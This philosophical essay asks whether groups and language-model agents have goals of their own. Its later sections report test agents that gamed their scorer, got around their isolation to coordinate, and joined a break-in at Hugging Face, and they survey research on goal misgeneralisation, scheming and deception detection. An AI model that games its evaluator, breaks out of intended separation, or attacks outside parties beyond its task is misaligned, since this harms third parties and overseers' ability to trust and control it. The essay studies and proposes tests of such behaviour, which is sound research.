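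Rajcic and Søgaard got the opposite result. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then used classifiers to try to identify each network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that no recognisable trace of it remains in the weights. But their networks were linear, so multiplying a network's weights together is enough to work out everything it does. If networks trained on different tasks behaved differently, the weights did contain the information and the classifiers failed to extract it. Sorting points into two groups is also a very minimal example of a goal.

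Their better argument is about a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. A researcher who understood its brain perfectly might find a representation of yellow and none of cheese. To explain why the mouse keeps ending up with cheese, she would also need to know what is yellow in its surroundings. To find out whether it was after cheese or yellow things, she could put a yellow sponge in the maze.

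## Whose goal an outcome serves when no member aimed at it

Researchers can apply a formal measure of goal-directedness to one termite or to the whole colony, but the measure doesn't determine which they should model. The choice matters when many agents together produce something that none of them aimed at. The result may be a goal of the group, it may serve the separate goals of members who never thought about it, or it may not be a goal at all.

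### Merton on unexpected results

The sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* lists reasons why people's actions have results they didn't expect. Merton pointed out that an unexpected result needn't be bad, and warned that people may claim afterwards to have meant whatever happened, like the rider who fell off his horse and said he was only dismounting. To check such a claim, Merton would ask whether the stated purpose makes sense of what the person did, given the situation and what else the observer knows about them.

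The first two causes on Merton's list are ignorance, which includes not having time to find out more, and error, as when people assume that what worked before will work again. People may also want an immediate result so badly that they don't consider any others. Or they may act from values that tell them to do something regardless of its results. In an example Merton took from Max Weber, some Protestants worked hard and spent little because they thought it was their duty, and so they grew rich, which made it harder for them to keep living austerely. Finally, a public prediction can change what it predicts. Marx predicted that wealth would become concentrated while workers sank into misery, but socialist preaching encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process.

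Merton's causes explain why a result surprises people, but not why they didn't intend it. Someone who cuts across the corner of a park may know that a path will form there without intending to make one. So even if people had no ignorance and made no errors, they would still produce many results that nobody aimed at.

### Orders that nobody designed

Writers of the Scottish Enlightenment had already described such results. Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design" (quoted in the Online Library of Liberty's *Portrait of Adam Ferguson*). In 1776 Adam Smith described a merchant who seeks only his own gain and is led "by an invisible hand" to benefit society. In the twentieth century Friedrich Hayek made these unplanned orders central to his work. He wrote that social theory has something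 to study only because they exist (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*). Hayek held that language and morals evolved without anyone foreseeing the outcome, though people once thought some genius had invented them.

An order of this kind need not be anyone's goal, because the members' own reasons can explain it completely. The walkers in the park want to save half a minute, and worn grass is easier to walk on, so later walkers follow earlier ones. Attributing a goal to the crowd would explain nothing further. The same kind of process also produces orders that everybody hates. On a busy motorway, one driver brakes slightly, the driver behind brakes harder, and a traffic jam forms. As cars leave at the front and join at the back, the jam may last for an hour, longer than any one car spends in it, even though every driver in it wants to get out.

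Markets are a harder case. In Hayek's example from 1945, tin becomes scarce and its price rises. Manufacturers who don't know the cause use less tin, and others find substitutes. The higher price also makes new mines worth opening, so the shortage shrinks. This is negative feedback, and it can work by several routes, so on the feedback and plasticity accounts the market has the goal of balancing supply and demand. Hayek himself denied that a spontaneous order has a purpose of its own, though people can use it for theirs. Both claims can be true, since a goal in the broad sense needn't be a purpose. But the goal is narrower than Smith's invisible hand suggests. If poor people can't afford bread, the bread market can balance while they go hungry, and nothing in it works to correct that.

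### Elster's demand for a mechanism

Social scientists have often explained a practice by a benefit that nobody intended. In 1949 Merton called such benefits "latent functions" and gave the example of Hopi rain ceremonies, which don't produce rain but do gather scattered members of the group. That benefit alone doesn't show why the Hopi hold the ceremonies.

The philosopher Jon Elster objected to this step in 1982, mainly when criticizing Marxist writers who explained institutions by how well they served capitalism. He granted that practices often have benefits that nobody intended or noticed, but denied that such benefits alone explain why the practices exist. He accepted a benefit as an explanation only if the practice benefits some group and that benefit, acting through the group, causes the practice to continue. This is much like Wright's condition that a thing must occur because of what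 it does.

Uniting the group could help keep the rain ceremonies going in two ways. Groups without them may drift apart, leaving nobody to teach the next generation, while groups that hold them survive. Or people may come back because they enjoyed the company. But if people hold the ceremonies only because their parents taught them that doing so brings rain, and would hold them however little they saw of one another, the unity is a by-product. An observer who sees only that the ceremonies unite people can't tell which of these explanations is true.

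Elster thought functional explanation had no place in social science because societies have nothing like natural selection. A blog post on his paper, *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012), replies that Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett have proposed something similar for ideas and customs, which people copy and which compete to survive. This shows that such a mechanism is possible, but anyone who relies on it still has to show that useful customs spread more than useless ones. G. A. Cohen gave a better reply, arguing that people can have good evidence that a thing exists because of its benefits before they know the mechanism, as naturalists did before Darwin. Elster's demand for a mechanism is therefore too strict as a rule about what anyone may believe, though it remains a good guide to what would settle the matter. *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*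 (Schwartz, 1993) even argues that Elster's emphasis on mechanisms defends functional explanation better than Cohen's own account does.

### How termites build

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed that each termite worker responds to traces that other workers have left in the nest, which he called stigmergy. The workers don't need a leader or a plan, because the half-built nest affects where each one picks up or drops its next pellet.

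Biologists still disagree about which traces matter. Many computer models assume that termites add a "cement pheromone" to fresh pellets, but Facchini, Rathery and colleagues call the evidence for one weak in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* (2024). They gave small groups of *Coptotermes gestroi* workers a thin disk of damp clay, covered with pellets that no termite had marked, and put two clay pillars in the middle. The workers picked up pellets all over the disk but dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and around the edge of the disk.

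The tips were both the highest and the most sharply curved places, so the researchers replaced the pillars with a thin wall. Its top was the same height all along but curved most sharply at the two ends. In 7 of 11 trials the deposits were concentrated at the ends, which suggests that curvature matters more than height. But curvature couldn't explain the deposits around the edge of the disk, because the researchers had smoothed that edge almost flat. Water evaporates quickly from both the disk's edge and the pillars' tips. It leaves the tips quickly because they are sharply curved, and the edge because damp clay meets dry plastic there. Facchini and his co-authors conclude that termites probably detect curvature through evaporation.

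A rule like this can produce a pillar without any worker aiming at one. A small bump loses water faster than the surface around it, so workers drop pellets there. As the bump grows, its tip keeps drying quickly and workers add more pellets. *A growth model driven by curvature reproduces geometric features* (2020) describes the shape of the surface as both the main ingredient and the main outcome of such growth. It also cautions that pheromones may still play a part, since their concentration might vary with curvature. The experiments covered only the first stages of building, by small groups in a dish, so they don't show that evaporation governs a whole mound.

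### What colonies repair

A worker fails the tests of persistence and plasticity for the mound. If an experimenter supplies a useless clay pillar, workers build on it, and no worker has shown any sign of checking whether the result helps the nest. A colony might still pass these tests.

The best evidence that colonies correct damage comes from a trial of termite poison. In *Elimination of Coptotermes lacteus (Froggatt)*, researchers cored holes in the mounds of an Australian species in January 2012, and the termites repaired every hole within seven days. After another round of coring, in a wet and cold week, they worked more slowly but eventually repaired all but one. Repair then stopped in the poisoned mounds and declined more gradually in the untreated ones. The colonies showed persistence by restoring the outer wall after damage and resuming work after delays. Social insects don't repair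 every kind of damage, however. According to *Nest Entrance Architecture and the Regulation of Foraging Activity*, harvester ants left chambers open at six collapsed nest entrances throughout 12 days of observation.

Keeping the air fresh or the temperature steady is different from restoring a wall. *Termite mound architecture and climate control* reports that nests vary by at most about 4°C in a day while the air outside varies by up to 20°C. The termites achieve this mainly by passive means, such as where and how they build. A wine cellar also stays cool in summer, and nobody attributes a goal to it. Korb and Linsenmair (2000), in *Thermoregulation of termite mounds*, found that only large colonies of *Macrotermes bellicosus* kept their nests at a constant 30°C, although small colonies have the same kind of workers. They attribute the warmth to heat from the termites and the fungi they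 grow, and to how well a big mound holds heat.

Evidence of plasticity is also mixed. This species builds thin-walled mounds with many ridges on the savannah and thick-walled domes in cooler forest (Korb and Linsenmair, 1998, *Experimental heating of Macrotermes bellicosus mounds*). These could be different means to the same end, but Korb and Linsenmair's *The effects of temperature on the architecture and distribution of Macrotermes bellicosus* (1998) reports that forest nests stay below the best temperature. The thick walls may help without being enough, or workers following one local rule may produce different shapes in different climates. *Termite Mound Architecture, from Function to Construction* notes that a mound adapted to local conditions "does not imply a purposeful design".

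Colonies pass the test of persistence for an intact wall, but it is still unclear whether ventilation or temperature is a goal. If an intact wall is a goal, it is the colony's. Bourrat and Barron, whose relocation test favours colonies over workers, call it a metonymic fallacy to credit a part with a goal that belongs only to the whole. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit the whole with its parts' goals, as if a traffic jam had a destination because every driver in it has one.

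### Three judges and a contract

Unlike termites, the members of a human group can discuss what the group should think. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. They define an agent as anything that represents how things are, prefers them to be a certain way, and acts to change them when they aren't. A company that monitors its sales, wants them to be higher and changes its prices seems to do all this. But to act sensibly over time, it also has to keep its judgements consistent, which is hard for a group.

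Suppose three judges must decide whether a man is liable for breaking a contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break its terms? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma. If the court votes only on liability, the man wins, but the court can't give reasons that a majority of its members accept. If it votes on the premises and infers the conclusion, it holds him liable although two of the three judges think he isn't liable.

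The gap can be wider if liability has a third condition and each judge rejects a different one. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so the court finds the man liable, although every judge thinks he isn't. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a voting rule will sometimes produce incomplete or inconsistent judgements if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from the members, gives all members equal weight, and settles each question only by the votes on that question, in the same way for every question. To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes hold a view that doesn't match what its members think about that question. List and Pettit conclude that the group has, in this sense, a mind of its own. The proof doesn't require the members to be people, so it would also apply to a panel of AI agents.

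### The individualist reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* credits Max Weber with the demand that social scientists explain social phenomena by individual actions, and those actions by what the individuals think and want. An individualist can explain the verdict by noting that the three judges agreed to vote on the premises and accept whatever followed, and then did so. None of them wanted this verdict, but all intended to apply the procedure. A spreadsheet could have combined their votes, and nobody would say the spreadsheet believed the man was liable.

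List and Pettit accept much of this. They think a group consists only of its members and how they are organised. They argue that nobody could work out the court's view on liability from the judges' views on liability alone. That is true, but it shows only that the court's view differs from its members' views, not that the court is an agent.

How the judges vote can show how much their own aims matter. Judge B, who thinks the man isn't liable, could lie and vote that there was no contract. The majority would then reject that premise and the man would win. If the judges often voted like this, what each judge wanted would best explain the court's verdicts. But if they voted honestly and accepted verdicts they disliked, treating the court as a single body would often predict its decisions better.

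Agency also takes more than consistency. A court that applies a rule once has little more claim to a purpose than a spreadsheet does. A company has a much stronger claim if it decides to open a factory, looks for a site, turns down a deal that would use up the money, and finds another site when the first falls through. Its commitment plays all three of Bratman's roles, even if every manager who voted for the factory has since left. Followers of Searle will say that the company has only as-if intentions because it isn't conscious. On most of the other accounts, I see little reason to deny that it has a goal.

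### Organisms and natural selection

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha distinguishes two habits that biologists easily confuse. One is to treat an evolved organism as an agent whose goals are survival and reproduction and whose traits are ways of pursuing them. The other is to treat natural selection itself as an agent, often called Mother Nature, who chooses among variants to get the best design.

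Okasha defends the first habit when an organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved to work together towards one end. A cheetah's legs, lungs and eyes all help it catch prey. This condition can fail, for instance when some genes spread at the expense of the rest of the body. The condition also helps to explain why insect colonies are better candidates than most groups. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes William Morton Wheeler, who could find no purpose in an ant colony beyond maintaining itself until it could produce other colonies. Most workers can serve that end better than they could serve any separate end of their own.

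He distrusts the second habit largely because selection doesn't reliably produce what such an agent would choose. In a forest, for example, a tree that grows slightly taller than its neighbours gets more light, so selection favours height, and after many generations all the trees are tall. They get roughly as much light as they would if all were short, but each has to grow and support a huge trunk. It makes sense to describe each tree as competing for light, but nobody who wanted the forest to do well would have chosen this result. An observer who attributes a goal to selection will therefore expect improvement that need not occur, and may mistake the joint result of many competing organisms for something a planner wanted.

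### Finding the right level

The most useful evidence comes from disturbing the outcome and seeing who or what restores it. Suppose all the petrol stations in a town charge the same high price. A regulator suspects the owners of keeping it up, but they say they each just copy the station across the road. If one station cuts its price and the owners really are only copying, the lower price should spread and last. If they want to keep the price high, they may cut their prices for a while, to make undercutting unprofitable, and then go back to the old price. If each owner was also willing to lose money to restore the high price, it would be a goal of the members. If the price kept returning although no owner considered the town's overall price when making decisions, it would be a goal of the system at most. If nothing restored it, the high price would be a by-product of copying.

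A biologist could test whether termites maintain fresh air or only an intact wall by blocking an air duct deep inside a mound without damaging the outside. If workers opened other ducts until the air was fresh again, ventilation would be a goal of the colony. If individual workers moved from place to place and did whatever the air required, some of the credit would belong to them. But if workers left the air stale and kept patching wherever the soil dried fastest, the colony would be maintaining only its wall, and ventilation could be a goal only on an account like Wright's, which depends on the past.

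## Whether language-model agents have goals or intentions of their own

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It becomes an agent when somebody connects it to tools and lets it act repeatedly, for example by running commands on a computer. People assign goals to such an agent by typing them in. There is disagreement about whether it ever pursues a goal of its own that nobody assigned, and whether it intends anything it does. The disagreement persists even though experimenters can change the program's target, run the same episode a thousand times and record everything that happens inside it.

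### The coin and the end of the level

In 2022 Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues showed that a program's success at a task can reveal little about its goal. They trained a program to play CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program usually kept running to the end. It dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, so it hadn't lost the ability to play. Its training record was equally consistent with the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level.

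They found something similar in a game where a program earned its reward by opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every available key was a good policy. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the program kept collecting keys it had no use for. It had apparently come to pursue keys, a means to its assigned goal, whether or not they served that goal.

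In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked inside one of these programs, a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. In new mazes it sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending on the layout. They found eleven places in the network where activity tracked the position of the cheese. By altering that activity, they could partly steer the program towards a spot with no cheese. This is much better evidence of a goal than success in the mazes, because changing the supposed goal changed where the program went.

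### How hard a model tries

A language model gets its task in words, and it may fail because it can't do the task or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their score is

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is how well the model does on average, *R*₀ is how well it would do by choosing at random, and *R*\* is how well it would do if it used its abilities fully. A weak model that does its best scores 1, and a strong model that makes little effort scores close to 0.

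In one of their tasks, a model gets three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure any block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, with a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. To estimate *R*\*, the researchers first asked the model only to work out the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who made errors of that size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

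Two blocks picked at random from five make a tower 15 centimetres tall on average, and the tallest two make one about 17.5 centimetres tall. Suppose a model measures single blocks well enough that it could nearly always find the tallest two, but its towers average only 16.5 centimetres. It gains 1.5 centimetres over random picking out of a possible 2.5, so its score is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

Other tasks required a model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the program replaced one action in five with a random one. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most didn't use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and scored so close to the maximum that their shortfall may have been due to chance.

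All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got a reading of 11.32 centimetres for one, although no block was taller than 10. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then started building anyway. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did somewhat better, but still worse than its abilities allowed.

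The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and mostly in the same order on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests the score measures something fairly stable about a model. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the models are now old. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to finish quickly or keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be pursuing a second goal rather than lacking effort, and its score would be low in either case. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can't show whether a model has any others.

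### Maps and plans inside a model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a model's behaviour with what they could read from its internal activity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move one square at a time through a grid to a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The model could see the whole grid, so it did not need to explore.

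The agent chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, so it was not just running to one side, as the CoinRun program did.

The researchers then added a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model always fetched it and reached the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if it had no preference. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress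 in games. That association could produce a weak goal of collecting keys, which nobody assigned, or just a tendency to drift towards them. Requiring extra steps to reach the key would help to distinguish between the two.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that learn to predict something from the model's internal activity. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid and was right about 70 per cent of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions. The researchers treated its output as the model's own map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map.

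The researchers conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from a blurred map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but the 58 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a map with the goal in the wrong place would make many wrong moves look right by luck. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the single most likely map. They got better predictions by allowing for several possible positions, but this also gives a move more chances to count as right.

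Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 66 per cent of the time using activity recorded just after the model had reasoned about the grid, and 42 per cent of the time using activity from before the reasoning. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The probe did much worse on longer sequences. Using activity from before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in about 7 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. So the model's activity contained some information about its moves several steps ahead, but hardly a detailed plan.

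A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used the map, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they altered every layer of the network at once, at certain points in the text. They leave open whether the map causes the moves. Mini's group had come closer to showing a causal link for the cheese, in a much simpler program.

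### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were after

The models in these experiments had small tasks and few ways to go beyond them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent's task was to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, any other method counted as failure. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified flaw can't be used in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, which means that many agents could not have completed their task as instructed.

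METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had shared. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack.

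The agents seemed to be after a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. They held back because they had concluded the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't got in the specified way, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly part of this effort rather than an attempt to steal answers.

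These models write out reasoning before they act, and that reasoning is part of the evidence. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation with the same title, says the most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Some mentioned finding solutions to particular tasks or getting resources that the agents could share. Their behaviour supports the most common reason. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they could already produce the flags, so stolen answers would have been little use to them.

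The agents' written reasons form a series like that of Anscombe's man at the pump. They attacked Hugging Face to see records of other test runs, which they wanted so that they could learn about the scorer and get a passing score. Some also behaved as Bratman would expect of agents with plans. When a shared file that belonged to one agent disappeared, another agent tested its own copy, looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, and announced a countdown so that others could object before it replaced the file.

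Harm to Hugging Face, by contrast, had no role in the plan. If someone had published the scorer's code, most of the agents would have had no reason to attack the company. They wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined it anyway. The harm was therefore a side effect, like the neighbour's burning car, while the break-in was a means, like the garage fire.

It is less clear whether the agents had also adopted a goal of helping one another. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined it, and many wrote about helping their "peers". Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might teach the others something. However, some of these agents had almost used up their budgets, and others thought the scorer would reject them anyway, so they were giving up very little.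 One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations. An agent might have taken another agent's message as an instruction, in which case helping was much closer to an assigned task.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their account is uncertain. Most transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to search and summarise them. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Their summaries may therefore have made the agents in the incident look better coordinated, or better intentioned, than they were. The investigators couldn't question the internal OpenAI model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. Their investigation did not cover how training had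 produced the behaviour.

The sharp drop in the agents' activity at Hugging Face on 12 July is also inconclusive evidence about their aims. They had found little there about the scorer, so their activity would be expected to drop if the break-in was only a means to an end. But many of their runs ended at about the same time, which would have reduced the activity whatever their aims were.

These agents may have been pursuing a passing score, much as the CoinRun program pursued the end of the level. In most tests, an agent passes by doing the task properly, but when the task is impossible, it can pass only by some other means. Someone could object that a passing score was the goal the agents were assigned, and that they merely ignored the rules attached to it. The records of the incident are consistent with both explanations.

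### The case for beliefs and desires

Christian List, who with Philip Pettit argued that some groups are agents, applies a similar standard to machines. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, he proposes asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. By this standard, the agents at OpenAI have a good claim to be intentional agents. They had correct flags and didn't submit them, which would be baffling unless we suppose that they wanted to pass and wrongly believed that the scorer would reject the flags. Nobody has an equally short explanation based on which words the network was likely to produce next.

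Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some existing agents have beliefs and desires. They discuss programs that store observations, goals and plans as sentences and use a language model to decide what to do next. For example, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town in 2023 and gave one character the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited other characters, and several came. Some philosophers think that a desire is an inner representation with the right influence on behaviour, and the stored sentence about the party seems to be one. Others think that wanting something means being disposed to act in certain ways, or behaving in ways that others can predict by assuming you want it. The character meets those conditions too.

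Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then ask whether things can go well or badly for such a program. According to one common theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. According to another, it goes well to the extent that she has goods such as knowledge and achievement, whether or not she enjoys them. If the program has desires, knows things and achieves things, it would seem to have wellbeing under both theories. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that wellbeing doesn't require consciousness, though many people would object that nothing can be good or bad for a thing that feels nothing. They claim only that the possibility that some programs have wellbeing deserves to be taken seriously.

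Each step of their argument is reasonable, but the conclusion may make a reader doubt the first. Anybody could give the character in the town a new desire by editing a line of text, and it is hard to believe that doing so could improve her life. A novelist's notes also contain sentences about what the characters want. If the language model is only working out what such a character would do, the desire belongs to a character in a story, and it doesn't follow that anything in the computer wants a party. Goldstein's own view of language models in general is more cautious. HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?* (2025), a university magazine article about his research, gives the headline answer "No, not yet".

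### Anecdotes, role-play and reflexes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers don't want, with attempts to teach language to apes. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers were delighted when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". They collected such stories without working out how often she would produce a suitable pair of signs by chance. Herbert Terrace later analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting him.

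Summerfield and colleagues argue that some evidence of scheming is weak. People often repeat the story that GPT-4 lied to a TaskRabbit worker it was trying to hire to solve a CAPTCHA, but they seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. In other experiments, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then gave it a chance to do so by disabling a safeguard. A model that disables the safeguard may just be following its instructions. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if the model sometimes recommended the second dessert, although it would be wavering between two instructions in much the same way.

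Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anybody. The comparison is a good reason not to infer much from what a model does in one invented story. It is less reassuring when the model can act outside the story, because an actor who robs a real bank while playing a gangster has still committed a crime. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a real company, so the incident is more than an anecdote. But it had no control condition, such as a group of agents with the same tasks and no way to communicate, and Summerfield and colleagues would want one before drawing conclusions about the agents' goals.

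Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why it is particularly hard to show that a model intends to deceive. The model might have learned a habit of producing misleading text without representing anyone's beliefs. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door as if it needs to go out, and then plays in the garden, may be trying to mislead its owner or may merely have learned that whining opens the door. One could test this by watching what the dog does when the owner is obviously sceptical.

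A model may also be playing a part. Smith and colleagues tried a published test in which the model is a secret agent with a reason to lie to the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a thriller. A prompt may also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise, so it may not have been lying.

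A language model's goals are hard to identify because we are unsure both what it wants and what it believes, and many combinations of the two fit the same reply. With an animal, we can usually guess that it wants food or safety, and then work out what it believes from what it does. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to study than models that only converse, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

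The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence, but it isn't a complete record of their thinking. In experiments that Summerfield and colleagues describe, models often changed their answers when researchers gave them a hint, but mentioned the hint in their reasoning only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. Smith and colleagues nonetheless think written reasoning is good evidence for now, because current models have trouble carrying out complicated deception without writing down the plan. Their argument supports Wijk and colleagues, who infer the agents' main aim from days of reasoning and coordinated work. A single sentence in which an agent says why it joined is weaker evidence.

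### Borrowed goals and consciousness

Where an agent's goal came from doesn't settle whose it is now. Users assign language-model agents some of their goals, developers train in others, and the models have learned from human writing how people behave when they want something. One might conclude that the agents do pursue goals, but only ones borrowed from people, as a corkscrew's purpose is. But children also get many of their goals from their parents, and the agents at OpenAI, unlike a corkscrew, kept working on the scorer for days in ways that no person had told them to. A better test of whether a goal is still borrowed is what the agent does when the person who assigned it withdraws it.

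For Searle, an agent that was never conscious would have only as-if goals, however persistently it pursued them. Many people who worry about AI reply that this makes no difference to what the agent will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, write that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". An essay in The Hinternet, an online magazine, objects that it matters for prediction whether AI becomes conscious and wants things, and that much of their argument makes sense only if it does.

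Supporting this objection requires an example of something a conscious agent would do and an equally capable unconscious one wouldn't. Stockfish doesn't seem to provide one, since anyone can predict, without knowing whether it has experiences, that it will take a free queen. The agents at OpenAI did a great deal of harm, which one can also explain without mentioning experience. But perhaps only conscious creatures come to care about new things on their own account. If so, knowing whether an agent is conscious would help to predict what it will do once it has no assigned task, which is hard to predict from its record on assigned tasks.

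The law could avoid some of these questions. In 2024 Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed treating AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and judging the people who build and use them by objective standards such as reasonable care. A court could then hold a company responsible for a break-in without deciding whether its AI agents meant to commit one. The Model Penal Code's definition of acting purposely would be harder to apply to the agents themselves, because it requires a "conscious object".

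### Separating an adopted goal from a side effect

Researchers could investigate what goals agents like these pursue by recreating the situation safely. They would give agents impossible tasks in a sealed system and hide harmless notes about the scorer where the agents could find them. If many agents again looked for information about the scorer, they might be doing so only to get a passing score, or finding that information might have become a goal in its own right, as collecting keys apparently did in the game with the chests.

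The first experiment would apply Ward and his co-authors' test for intention by guaranteeing some agents a passing score. These agents would learn at the start that they had already passed, and could confirm this in the scoring system. If they stopped looking for the notes while the other agents continued, they had been looking in order to pass. The researchers would have to check that the agents believed they had passed, for instance by seeing whether they stopped submitting answers, because an agent that suspects a trick might keep searching just to be safe.

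If agents that believed they had passed kept searching, they might have adopted the goal of understanding the scorer, or they might be searching out of habit, like the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Moving the notes and closing the usual route to them would help distinguish the two. An agent acting from habit should repeat the old steps and then give up or do something else, while one that had adopted the goal should look for another route to the notes. The researchers could also replace the task with an unrelated one that had no scorer, such as summarising a report, and see whether any agents went back to the notes.

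Testing whether an agent has the goal of helping other agents needs a separate experiment. An agent that could still pass its own task would receive a request for help that it could answer only by failing that task. The user would forbid some agents to answer such requests and give others no instructions about them. Some requests would be worded as orders and others as a stranger's passing remark. An agent that responds only to orders, and only when the user hasn't forbidden it, is probably following instructions. An agent that fails its own task to respond to a stranger's remark, even though the user forbade it, is much more likely to have adopted the goal of helping.

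To meet the objections of Summerfield and colleagues, the researchers should decide in advance what would count as a search, run each version many times, and repeat the experiments with a dull cover story that doesn't sound like hacking. People should read a random sample of the transcripts. Researchers with access to the network could also do what Mini's group did with the cheese, by finding and altering the activity that tracks what the agent is looking for. They could then see whether the agent starts looking for something else and finds new ways round obstacles to reach it.
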